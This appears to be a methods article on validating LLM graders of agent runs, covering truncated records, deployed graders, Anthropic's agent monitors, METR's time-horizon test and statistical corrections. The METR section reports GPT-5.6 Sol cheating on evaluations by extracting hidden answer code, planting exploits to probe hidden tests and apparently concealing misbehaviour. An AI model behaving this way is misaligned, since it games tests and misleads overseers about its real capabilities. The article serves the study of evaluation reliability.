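This comparison measures the total loss. Adding two more groups would show how much of it comes from the shortened record and how much from the grader. The table continues the refund example, and its figure for the grader with the full record is invented.

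| Who judges | What they see | Faulty runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Experts (reference) | Full transcript and final state | 30 of 30 |
| Other experts | Final reply | 10 of 30 |
| Grader | Full transcript and final state | 27 of 30 |
| Grader | Final reply | 10 of 30 |

Experts who see only the reply miss 20 faulty runs, and those misses are due to the shortened record. The grader misses 3 faulty runs even with the full transcript, so those are errors in its judgement. The experts in the second row have to be different people from those in the first, who might remember what they saw in the transcript.

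The web and phone studies come closest to this design because their annotators saw the full run and many of their graders did not. Both studies also varied what one grader saw while keeping the human labels fixed. But neither had people judge from the graders' shorter records, so it is unclear how many of the graders' mistakes an expert would also have made with the same record.

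## Graders in deployed use

Companies check their deployed graders with whatever is available, such as manual reviews, staff opinions or automatic logs of what changed. In the four cases below, the check covers only part of what a reader would take the published score to mean.

### A quality gate for an ordering agent

Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied the grader built into a commercial agent that takes food and drink orders. The agent searches the menu, fills a cart, answers questions and places the order once the customer confirms it. The version they examined serves a Singapore coffee brand whose customers write in English and Mandarin.

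The agent was in commercial use, but a program generated the study's conversations by combining a scenario, such as a large group order or a cancellation, with a language and a length of five to nine customer messages. The scenarios were weighted towards those in which the agent has to keep track of several turns, and these produce the defects that the automatic checks were worst at catching. The checks would probably miss a smaller share of defects in conversations with real customers.

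The grader gave each conversation three pass-or-fail marks, for understanding what the customer wanted, keeping to the brand's tone and personalising the service. It could also note a suspected bug. Separate software, called the gate, decided whether the conversation passed overall.

Human reviewers then read the conversations and tool calls in full. They confirmed 23 defects in a batch of 100 conversations, and the gate had not failed any of them. In the first 31 of these conversations, the reviewers had found nine recurring problems, of which the automatic system had caught two. The "one in five" in the title comes from a running estimate of about 18% over several batches, and that estimate mixes different units.

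These figures are weak evidence about the grader, because the gate never used the grader's marks. The gate failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, returned nothing or broke a fixed rule. The two captured problems seem to have come from the log of the grader's low marks instead, since the gate had passed all of those conversations.

The grader's notes are more informative. In a later set of 220 conversations, the gate again passed everything, but the grader noted a suspected bug in 125. A keyword search assigned 114 of these notes to problems with the cart or the confirmation step. The grader had filed 113 of them under brand voice, because the rubric had no criterion for keeping track of an order. The rubric didn't cover 15 of the 30 recurring problems that reviewers found across all batches.

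In one scenario, a customer asked what was in the cart, then mentioned a dairy allergy they had just remembered and told the agent to confirm anyway. A grader has to compare the allergy with the cart's contents to judge the agent's response. The grader recorded this case under brand voice, so a developer looking through the low marks for safety problems would not have found it.

In one place Zhang and colleagues describe the grader as scoring the transcript, and in another as scoring only the last turn, so it is unclear whether a shortened record caused any of the misses. They rate the grader as better at catching problems visible in a single reply, such as an answer in the wrong language, than problems that develop over several turns. But they give no counts for these ratings, and they rate its detection of confirmation problems "very low" although 105 of its notes were about the confirmation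 step.

They conclude that the grader often detects the defect but the system discards the observation. This may overstate how often the grader detects defects, because nobody checked the 125 notes against the conversations. In a separate exercise, two people labelled 80 conversations without seeing the grader's output. One found defects in 15 and the other in 9. Those counts and the published kappa of 0.61 imply that at least one of them found a defect in 16 conversations, or 20%, whereas the grader had written notes on 57% of its set.

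If the two sets are comparable, about two-thirds of the notes concerned conversations in which neither person would have seen a defect, even if the grader caught every defect they saw. Some of those notes may be right, since each person probably missed some defects. But the paper recommends letting such notes fail a conversation, which would have rejected more than half of the 220 conversations. A developer would need to measure the false-alarm rate before making that change.

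Zhang and colleagues also propose correcting a reported defect rate for the grader's known errors. For example, if a gate reports defects in 10% of cases, catches a fifth of all defects and raises no false alarms, the true rate is 50%. If it also flags 5% of sound cases, the true rate is about 33%. These figures are illustrative because the study didn't measure false alarms, and its detection rate counts recurring problems instead of individual turns. The correction can't help with a gate that reports no defects, because the estimate is then zero or less, even though the reviewers had found 23 defects.

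### Anthropic's R&D Automation Index

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced an index of how much of the company's own AI research and development its model Claude does. The ratings use a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, AI at AL3 can do large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, it "leads", completing most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises.

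Anthropic rated 26% of the work at AL4 in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. It rated more than 90% at AL3 or above, and none at AL5.

Claude reconstructed Anthropic staff members' weeks from messages on Slack, a workplace chat service, and from other internal documents. *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that records from July yielded about 15,000 tasks. Anthropic sorted them into 542 categories of varying detail, 378 of them in the most detailed tier. Claude investigated how staff did the work and what part AI played in it, and a separate Claude judge assigned the levels without having observed the work.

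Anthropic checked the judge against ratings by its staff. The judge gave the same level as a staff member 59% of the time and was within one level 97% of the time. Pairs of staff agreed on the level 35% of the time.

A judge can agree with staff more often than staff agree with each other, even if it has no information they lack, by choosing the most common rating. Suppose half the staff would rate a task AL3, a quarter AL2 and a quarter AL4. Two staff members picked at random would agree 37.5% of the time (0.5² + 0.25² + 0.25²), while a judge that answered AL3 would agree with a randomly picked staff member 50% of the time. Its agreement rate would be the same if the true level were AL2 and most of the staff had overestimated Claude's contribution.

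Even this effect doesn't fully explain Anthropic's figures. Let m be the share of staff who give a task the same level as the judge. For a given rate of agreement between pairs, m is largest when the remaining ratings are spread evenly, which here means half of them one level above the judge and half one level below. With 97% of ratings inside that range and pairs agreeing 35% of the time:

m² + (0.97 − m)² / 2 ≈ 0.35

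This gives m ≈ 0.48. If both comparisons covered the same tasks and staff rated them independently, the judge's exact agreement could be at most about 48%. The reported 59% might come from small samples or from different tasks in the two comparisons. The judge might also have used messages written by the same person whose rating it had to match, in which case part of the agreement would come from repeating that person's view of the work.

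The 97% figure is also less reassuring than it looks. About two-thirds of the work in the index is at AL3, and a judge that rated every task AL3 would be within one level of any staff rating from AL2 to AL4. A one-level error can also change whether Claude counts as "leading" the work. If the judge wrongly raised one in ten AL3 tasks to AL4 and made no errors in the other direction, about 7 of the 26 percentage points would be mistakes.

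The difference between AL3 and AL4 is how closely a person directs the work, which is hard to judge from Slack. Someone might write "Claude built the data pipeline" after an hour of corrections or after a single prompt. Colleagues who rate the work from a description may not know which it was, even if the people who did the work do.

Anthropic acknowledges that its own models made the ratings and may share errors. If Claude misreads a message when it reconstructs a task, the judge starts from that misreading. The judge is also Claude, so if Claude tends to credit AI with too much of the work, the judge won't correct for it. Checking the ratings for accuracy would require a step outside this process, such as reading the original session logs for a sample of tasks to see who made the plan and how often a person stepped in.

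The rise since February may be more trustworthy than the level, because a constant bias in the judge would affect both months. But staff may have written more about Claude's role as the company paid more attention to it, which would exaggerate the trend.

Anthropic plans to have independent evaluators work inside the company and monitor metrics such as this one. Outsiders will still depend on what Anthropic lets these evaluators publish. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, had extensive access to the company for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to keep confidential information from other AI developers.

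The same set of measurements includes Anthropic's automatic monitoring of its own agents. One system checks every action before the agent carries it out, and in August it blocked about 1 in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions. Another reviews finished work and flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, of which people review the 50 or so with the highest priority. Their review can show whether those flags are justified, but they would also have to read unflagged transcripts to estimate how much the monitors miss.

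### Success rated from conversations

Anthropic also uses Claude to study how its customers use AI. For its January 2026 *Anthropic Economic Index report*, the company had Claude answer set questions about anonymised transcripts from November 2025, including how successful Claude had been (Anthropic, 2026). The transcripts came from Anthropic's chat service and from its API, through which other companies' software uses the model.

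Several of the report's findings depend on these ratings. One is that success rates were lower for tasks that would take a person longer. Anthropic also used success rates to estimate how much of each occupation's work Claude can do, and found that it could do large parts of the work of data entry keyers and database architects. If Claude rates success too generously, those estimates will be too high.

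A conversation often ends before anyone knows whether the work succeeded. For example, a user might thank Claude for a spreadsheet formula and discover a month later that it leaves out a column. A user who says nothing after the last reply may be satisfied or may have given up. A grader that sees only the conversation can therefore misjudge success, and may do so more often on some tasks than on others. Faults are probably harder to notice during the conversation when the task is long. If so, success falls more steeply with task length than the grader's ratings do.

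Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) compared some of a model's ratings with telemetry, the data that software records automatically. It covers about 400,000 sessions in which people worked with Claude Code, the company's coding agent, between October 2025 and April 2026. The model read each transcript and labelled the main kind of work. More than 90% of the sessions it labelled as creating or modifying code also showed code changes in the telemetry.

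That figure is hard to interpret without knowing what share of all sessions changed code, and it leaves out sessions that changed code but received another label.

More importantly, this check measures the kind of work done, not its quality. Code that breaks a billing system can change as many lines as code that repairs it. The report therefore uses the transcript to measure success in two other ways. A session is a "judged success" if a model that has read all of it decides that the user achieved their goal. It is a "verified success" if there is also at least one piece of firm evidence, such as passing tests, a saved code change that matches the task, or the user's explicit approval.

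The choice of measure greatly affects the results. The table's last column uses a looser measure than judged success because it also counts sessions in which the user achieved only part of the goal.

| Sessions | Verified success | At least partial success |
|---|---|---|
| Users rated as novices | 15% | 77% |
| Users rated intermediate or higher | 28–33% | 91–92% |
| Sessions that changed code, software occupations | 34% | 89% |
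| Sessions that changed code, other occupations | 29% | 88% |

Requiring firm evidence of success protects against a grader that believes the agent's closing message. But the rate of verified success then also depends on whether users leave such evidence. Managers had the highest rate of any large occupational group, and Anthropic notes that they may just be more likely to say when they have got what they asked for. A programmer who copies good code into another project without commenting on it may leave no firm evidence.

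The report's main finding, that users with more expertise in the task succeed more often, has a similar problem. Claude rated both expertise and success from the same transcript, and one sign of expertise was what the user asked Claude to verify. A user who tells Claude to run the tests is therefore more likely to be rated highly for expertise, and the session is more likely to contain passing tests, which count as evidence of success. Some of the relationship between expertise and success may come from this overlap. Anthropic compared sessions of the same kind and estimated value, but that doesn't remove the overlap.

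The measure of abandonment also covers only a single session. Anthropic counts a session that ran into trouble as abandoned if a model judged it a failure and the telemetry shows no lines of code written. By this measure, novices abandoned 19% of such sessions and other users 5% to 7%. But someone who gave up on a confusing session and solved the problem in a new one would still appear to have abandoned the task.

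Anthropic says it can't observe whether anyone later used or discarded the code. It reports that its classifiers agreed with a strong reference model on most sessions, but if the models share a bias, this check has the same weakness as one Claude checking another. Anthropic doubts that human labels could serve as the standard, because the sessions may be too long and complex for people to label. OSWorld-Pro's annotators labeled long runs with high agreement, but the work is slow and would be possible only for a small sample of the 400,000 sessions.

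For code, researchers may also be able to recover some of the missing outcomes. With users' permission, they could check whether the changes from a sample of successful sessions were still in the project a few months later. Some good code gets replaced for unrelated reasons, so this would be an imperfect measure, but it wouldn't depend on a model's reading of the conversation.

### Cheating and the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol

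In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the length of software tasks that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could complete. Its measure, the 50% time horizon, is the time a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes the test as more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a whole day.

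METR detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested with the same standard agent software. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained details of the expected answer. In another, it put exploits into its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests.

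The time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR counted these attempts.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

The last row is the closest available estimate of what a grader would have reported if it had seen only whether the final work passed. It may be somewhat too high because METR's calculation counts every attempt to cheat as a success, though attempts can fail. It is still more than 20 times the standard estimate. According to Transformer, the standard estimate is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6's and behind Claude Mythos's, so the treatment of cheating could also change how the model ranks against its competitors.

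The effect is so large because the time horizon depends on how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose, as a simplification, that a model completes 60% of 8-hour tasks. If its success rate drops by 10 percentage points each time the length doubles, it reaches 50% at 16 hours. If cheating on the longest tasks reduces the drop to 2 points, it reaches 50% only after five doublings, at 256 hours. No task in the suite is nearly that long, so the 256-hour figure is an extrapolation. METR considers 270 hours well beyond the range in which its tasks give reliable results.

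Leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about the model's limits. The upper end of the resulting confidence interval is 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work.

The intermediate submissions show what a shortened record can hide. A model can use an exploit to learn about the hidden tests, then submit ordinary-looking code that passes them, and a grader that received only the final submission would have no sign of the exploit. The agent's own account may not reveal it either, since METR also saw signs that the model concealed misbehaviour. METR had access to the model's unedited reasoning for the evaluation, but its post doesn't explain how METR identified the cheating or estimate how much METR missed.

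The standard figure could therefore be wrong in either direction. Any cheating that METR missed counts as an honest success and makes the horizon too long. The horizon is too short if METR mistook honest work for cheating, or if the model cheated on tasks it could have solved within the rules. METR adds that the prompts and the exact wording of the task instructions can influence how often a model cheats, so different instructions might have produced a different horizon for the same model.

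METR doesn't regard any of the three estimates as a robust measure of the model's capabilities. It concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models, but it based this on the long-term trend in AI progress and on other benchmark scores OpenAI shared. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, although METR reports that this review did not change its conclusions.

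## Fetching missing evidence and correcting for known error

When a record leaves out evidence that a grader needs, such as GPT-5.6 Sol's intermediate submissions, a developer can give the grader tools to open those submissions. Alternatively, the developer can leave the grader as it is, measure how often it errs on a sample of runs, and use that error rate to correct the overall failure rate.

### A grader that looks things up

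You and colleagues describe a grader that gathers its own evidence as a loop:

a_t ~ π(· | s_t),  o_t = Ω(a_t),  s_{t+1} = u(s_t, a_t, o_t),  ŷ = g(s_T)

Here s_t is all the information the grader has at step t, starting with the record and the criterion. The policy π picks an action a_t, such as a database query, and the environment Ω returns an observation o_t. The update u adds o_t to s_t. After T steps, g turns the accumulated information into the verdict ŷ. If T is zero, this is the same as the fixed-context grader.

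Suppose such a grader receives only the final reply in the tablet refund and has to decide whether the refund followed policy. It could work like this:

1. It forms a claim to test, which is that shop policy allows a refund to gift card 7250692.
2. It works out what would settle the claim, namely the policy and the order's original payment method.
3. It fetches both, and finds that the customer paid with that gift card.
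4. It passes the run on this criterion. If the order database were unavailable, it would abstain.

A developer can also choose the checks in advance, for example by having the grader look up the payment method in every refund case. The grader then can't skip the check, but it will find only the kinds of fault the developer foresaw. A grader that picks its own checks can follow up anything odd it notices. Sheshanarayana and Goli tested a limited version of such a grader, which could request only hidden steps from the recorded run.

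### AJ-Bench

Zhuge and colleagues introduced this kind of grader in 2025 as Agent-as-a-Judge. They compared its verdicts with human ones on DevAI, a benchmark that lets the grader inspect the environment but covers only one domain. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *AJ-Bench* that such tests were too small and too focused on checking code to show how well the approach works in general.

The paper's own benchmark has 155 tasks and 516 runs. In 61 of the tasks, an agent searches the web, for example to find three films that opened on the same day in China and the United States. Another 42 involve files or databases, and 52 involve slides, text documents or spreadsheets. For tasks other than web search, software replays the agent's recorded actions to rebuild the final state, and the grader inspects that state with tools. For web search, the grader can open pages and check the sources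 the agent cited.

Scripts or people supplied most of the correct verdicts, and people checked the scripts' results. For 27 of the search runs, the correct verdict came from a majority vote of six language models, so that part of the benchmark is weaker evidence.

Two models graded the whole benchmark both with and without tools. With tools, DeepSeek-V3.2's F1 score rose from 64.5% to 77.3%, and GPT-5-mini's from 59.0% to 72.4%. The best grader without tools, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 75.1%, so one cheaper model with tools beat it and the other came within three points.

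F1 here measures how well a grader identifies successful runs. The published error rates imply that half of the office runs were successful, so a grader that passed every run would score 67%. Without tools, GPT-5-mini scored below that on all three kinds of office task, between 45% and 64%. Part of its improvement with tools came from rejecting fewer successful runs.

The error rates in the table show this more directly. They are for DeepSeek-V3.2, which judged search answers item by item and each of the other runs as a whole.

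| Task | Detection rate, no tools | Detection rate, tools | False-alarm rate, no tools | False-alarm rate, tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search, long lists | 56% | 59% | 30% | 17% |
| Search, several steps | 79% | 64% | 49% | 17% |
| Files | 50% | 51% | 30% | 9% |
| Databases | 30% | 43% | 11% | 6% |
| Slides | 89% | 89% | 54% | 21% |
| Text documents | 61% | 72% | 25% | 17% |
| Spreadsheets | 67% | 81% | 28% | 21% |

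Giving the grader tools reduced false alarms on every kind of task, but it substantially improved error detection on only three of the seven. On file tasks, the grader still passed half of the failed runs even though it could open every file. On multi-step searches, it caught fewer errors with tools than without. Without tools, it also rejected about half of the correct items, so it was probably rejecting whatever it couldn't confirm.

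GPT-5-mini's detection rate rose more, from 63% to 91% on spreadsheets and from 60% to 82% on long lists. A developer who wants to catch faults therefore has to measure detection for each model and task. The office figures are rough because each kind had only 24 to 42 runs.

### Errors that remain after the grader has looked

Shi and colleagues sorted DeepSeek's errors by cause. Depending on the kind of task, 78% to 100% of them occurred because the grader misread what a tool returned or reasoned badly from correct evidence. Failing to use a tool, or using the wrong one, accounted for the rest. Similarly, Im's grader passed forbidden writes despite having the full transcript.

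In one case, an agent had to find files with duplicate content and move them to a new folder. The grader compared all the files and found seven pairs, each with one copy still in the original folder. The benchmark required the agent to move both copies. The grader considered that reading of the task, but accepted the agent's more lenient one as "defensible". It had all the evidence it needed and only had to decide which reading to apply.

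Another error occurred even though the grader judged the work correctly. An agent had to rename a file to "answer.html" and never did. The grader looked for the file, found that it didn't exist and wrote that the agent had not created it, but the system recorded a pass. The grader may have reached its token limit before giving a final verdict, or the software may have picked up an earlier verdict.

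Only some forms of extra effort helped. Raising the limit on the number of steps improved F1 on every kind of task tested, most of all when the limit had been very low. More reasoning had mixed effects, with GPT-5-mini scoring 72.4% at its low setting, 76.0% at medium and 73.8% at high. Tools can also lower scores, as they did for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on file tasks, from 69.8% to 62.7%. You et al. likewise found uneven gains when they compared five evidence-gathering graders on benchmarks of human preferences.

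Shi and colleagues report that the tools also make grading substantially more expensive. Each office run in AJ-Bench needed its own cloud machine, and the grader may call the model many times before it reaches a verdict. For budget reasons, the researchers tested only two models with tools on the whole benchmark.

### What a grader can't fetch

Some evidence was never recorded, so no grader can retrieve it. In the example of the 100 refunds, suppose the eligibility check leaves no trace in the logs or the database. A grader with tools could run the check itself to determine whether the customer was eligible. That would show whether the refund was justified, but not whether the agent had checked eligibility before issuing it.

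Other evidence disappears. An agent may correctly change an order while its status is "pending", and the shop may ship it an hour later. A grader that looks up the order the next day sees "shipped" and may conclude that the agent broke the rules. To prevent this, the developer has to store the state at the time of the action or keep a dated history of changes.

Shi and colleagues largely avoid this problem in AJ-Bench by leaving out searches that depended on changing prices or ratings, and office tasks whose final state varied when they replayed the actions. This is sensible for a repeatable test, but it removes the cases in which fetching evidence is hardest. A company also can't replay a real refund to see what happened.

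A grader with tools can also overlook a gap. In one AJ-Bench run, an agent had to fix a bug in a program for recognising objects in 3D scans. One layer of the network was set to take 256 inputs instead of 512, but the agent changed an unrelated line. The grader read the whole file, but the agent's mistake misled it into tracing the effects of that change at length, and it never checked the size of the faulty layer.

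Even the fetched evidence may be a shortened record. Web pages were often so long that the grader's own model summarised them before the grader used them. If the summary leaves out a release date, the grader lacks that date just as if it had never opened the page.

### Estimating the true failure rate

Since no grader is perfect, a developer may settle for knowing what share of runs failed without knowing exactly which ones. The share that the grader flags is a poor estimate because it includes false alarms and excludes missed faults.

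Let f be the true failure rate, d the detection rate and a the false-alarm rate. The grader flags a share d of the faulty runs and a share a of the sound ones, so the total share it flags, r, is:

r = f·d + (1 − f)·a

Solving for f gives:

f = (r − a) / (d − a)

This is the Rogan-Gladen estimate, after a 1978 paper by Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen on estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to LLM graders. The developer estimates d and a from an audit, in which people label a sample of runs that the grader has also judged.

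Suppose a grader flags 20% of 1,000 runs, and an audit shows that it detects 60% of faulty runs and wrongly flags 5% of sound ones. The corrected estimate of the share of faulty runs is (0.20 − 0.05) / (0.60 − 0.05), or about 27%. As a check, 273 faulty runs would produce about 164 correct flags and 727 sound runs would produce about 36 false alarms, which together match the 200 runs flagged.

For this grader, missed faults and false alarms cancel out when about 11% of runs are faulty. The raw share is too high when fewer runs are faulty and too low when more are, so two agents with failure rates of 5% and 27% would look more alike than they are.

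Lee and colleagues simulated 1,000 graded responses and 200 audited ones, with a detection rate of 70% and a false-alarm rate of 10%. The usual 95% confidence interval around the raw share almost never contained the true value. An interval around the corrected estimate, which allowed for uncertainty in both samples, contained the true value about 95% of the time.

### Rates measured on the wrong record

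The correction works only if d and a describe the grader as the developer uses it. It would fail, for example, if the developer validated the grader on full transcripts, where it detects 85% of faults, but ran it on short records, where it detects 60%.

| Rates used in the correction | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Estimated failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (raw share flagged) | | | 20% |
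| Measured on short records | 60% | 5% | 27% |
| Borrowed from full transcripts | 85% | 5% | 19% |

Correcting with the borrowed error rate gives an estimate that is further from the truth than the raw share but looks more trustworthy, because the developer can point to a validation study. Error rates therefore have to be measured on the same type of record the grader reads in use. The human labels should still come from people who see the full transcript and the final state.

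Lee and colleagues prove that the estimate stays valid when the audited runs and the new runs have different failure rates, as long as the grader's behaviour on faulty work and on sound work is the same in both sets. Shortening the record breaks this condition because it changes that behaviour.

In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) shows how badly borrowed rates can mislead. He borrowed them across models rather than across types of record, but the algebra is the same. Gemma 3 12B's accuracy on biology questions was 4.8 percentage points higher than Qwen 2.5 7B's. A grader built on Mistral Large barely distinguished Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones (the gap between d and a was 0.09), but did better on Qwen's (a gap of 0.38).

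The raw grades put Gemma 13 points behind. When Fiedler corrected both models' scores with the same error rates, the estimated gap grew to 33 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 19 to 49. The correction moved the estimate further from the true difference, which lay well outside the interval.

Checking whether the rates differ between models helps but is not enough. On mathematics questions, the difference between the two gaps was within the margin of error. The two models were almost equally accurate, yet the shared correction put Gemma between 3 and 16 points behind the other model.

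*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applied the correction on a larger scale. It used GPT-5.4 to decide whether pairs of items from reviews of scientific papers were similar. On 164 audited pairs, the model recognised 61 of the 70 similar pairs and 91 of the 94 dissimilar ones. The study used these rates to correct results for 65,704 pairs, and it lists as a limitation that the rates might not be constant across the whole set.

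### When the two rates converge

The estimate divides by d − a, so it becomes unstable when a grader flags faulty and sound runs at similar rates. If n is the number of graded runs, and the audit includes m_F faulty and m_S sound runs, the variance given by Lee and colleagues becomes, in the notation used here:

Var(f) ≈ [ r(1 − r)/n + f²·d(1 − d)/m_F + (1 − f)²·a(1 − a)/m_S ] / (d − a)²

With 1,000 graded runs and an audit of 100 faulty and 100 sound ones, the 95% margin of error on the 27% estimate is about 9 percentage points either way. A grader that detected only 25% of faults and raised false alarms on 15% of sound runs would flag about 18% of the runs, close to the first grader's 20%. But the margin of error on the estimated fault rate would be about 61 points, so the true rate could be almost anything.

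If d and a are equal, the grader flags the same share of runs whatever the true failure rate, and the formula divides by zero. This happens with a reply-only grader when the faults don't change the replies. The total variation distance between the records of faulty and sound runs limits how far apart d and a can be, so it limits how much any statistical correction can recover. If the records don't show the faults, the developer has to improve the records or have people inspect the runs.

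### Prediction-powered inference

A different correction uses the audit more directly. Prediction-powered inference starts with the share of runs the grader flagged and adds the average difference between the human labels and the grader's verdicts in the audit:

f = r + (share faulty in the audit − share flagged in the audit)

A refinement called PPI++ starts from the human labels and adds a weighted adjustment from the grader:

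f = share faulty in the audit + λ·(r − share flagged in the audit)

The method chooses the weight λ that minimizes the margin of error. If the grader is useless, λ goes to zero and the estimate uses only the human labels.

Suppose people audit 200 randomly chosen runs and find 50 faulty ones. The grader had flagged 30 of the faulty runs and 8 of the 150 sound ones, so it flagged 38 of the 200 audited runs, or 19%. It flagged 20% of another 1,000 runs. The table compares four ways to estimate the failure rate from these numbers.

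| Method | Estimated failure rate | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 25.0% | ±6.0 points |
| Rogan-Gladen | 26.8% | ±9.4 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | 26.0% | ±5.7 points |
| PPI++ | 25.6% | ±5.0 points |

In this example, the developer would do better to ignore the grader than to use the Rogan-Gladen estimate. Even PPI++ reduces the margin of error by only one point, about as much as labelling another 87 runs would.

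In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove that prediction-powered inference has a smaller variance than Rogan-Gladen in large samples, unless the grader is perfect. They also tested the methods on human votes about which of two models gave the better answer. Two graders judged three pairings of Claude Opus 4 with another model, and a random 10% of the votes served as the audit.

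In some pairings, the 90% intervals from the raw grades missed the true win rate every time. The Rogan-Gladen intervals always contained it, but they were 0.76 to 0.96 wide on a scale from 0 to 1. The PPI++ intervals had roughly the intended coverage and were 0.27 to 0.30 wide. Each audit contained only 41 to 49 votes, and the standard formula would give an interval about 0.24 to 0.26 wide from those votes alone. The graders were so weak on this task that their grades added essentially nothing to the audit votes.

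Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, gives a rule of thumb for when a grader is worth including, based on the squared correlation between its scores and the human ones. At 0.4, using the grader is about as good as having 1.5 times as many human labels, and below 0.2 he considers it too poor to use. The grader in the table has a squared correlation of 0.36. Arawjo's software does not report results based on fewer than 15 human labels.

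He also warns against skipping the correction because agreement is high. In his simulations with rating scales, tests on raw grader scores were most likely to find a nonexistent difference when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90, a range researchers often call "almost perfect". For pass-or-fail grades, higher kappa reduced this risk but didn't eliminate it. A small bias towards one agent hardly lowers agreement, but over thousands of runs it can look like a real difference between agents.

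Prediction-powered inference can give a wrong estimate when a developer reuses an old audit for a new version of the agent. Suppose the new version is better, and only 10% of its runs are faulty. The grader would flag about 11% of the new runs. Prediction-powered inference would add the old correction of 6 points and report 17%, while Rogan-Gladen would correctly report 10%. So the developer has to audit each new version, or use Rogan-Gladen, accept its wider margin of error, and trust that the grader's error rates haven't changed.

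Neither method is reliable when the correction is estimated on one kind of record and applied to another. On full transcripts, the grader with a detection rate of 85% would flag almost exactly as many runs as were faulty, so the correction estimated from an audit would be close to zero. With that correction, prediction-powered inference would put the failure rate on short records at about 20%, when the true rate was 27%.

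### Averages and single verdicts

Correcting the failure rate doesn't change the verdict on any run. In the first example, the grader flags 200 runs, of which about 164 are faulty, and passes 800, of which about 109 are faulty. The correction estimates how many faulty runs passed but doesn't identify them. That is good enough for comparing two versions of an agent, but it doesn't help in deciding whether to reverse one customer's refund or in choosing sound runs for training.

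Some methods estimate the uncertainty of single scores. *Analyzing Uncertainty of LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) uses conformal prediction, which puts an interval around each new score based on the grader's past errors on labelled examples. The study tested nine such methods on summaries and reasoning tasks, with intervals meant to contain the human score 90% of the time. Developers can have a person check the cases with wide intervals. But the 90% target applies across all cases, so the human score could fall outside the interval every time the work has a rare kind of fault that the record hides.

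### Choosing the runs to audit

All these corrections depend on which runs people label. Auditing only the runs the grader flagged covers most of the visible problems but, as with Anthropic's monitors, gives no estimate of the detection rate. Prediction-powered inference requires a random sample, and Arawjo found that the method's error rates can exceed their intended level when the labelled runs are not random.

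Random sampling requires a lot of labeling when faults are rare. If 5% of runs are faulty, people have to label about 2,000 to find 100 faulty ones. A developer can instead sample more heavily from the flagged runs, as long as they include some passed runs and weight each group properly in the calculation. Planting faults takes even less work, but the grader may detect planted faults more easily than an agent's own, as happened with early stops in Mohammadi's experiment.

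A grader's overall detection rate also depends on how common each fault is. Mohammadi's step-checking grader caught 96% of the runs that stopped early and 18% of those with invented promises. If the two faults were equally common, its detection rate would be 57%. If an update to the agent made invented promises three times as common as early stops, the rate would fall to about 38%, with no change to the grader or the record. A developer therefore needs to repeat the audit when the agent's behaviour changes, and also when the grader's model, its prompt or the software that shortens the record changes.
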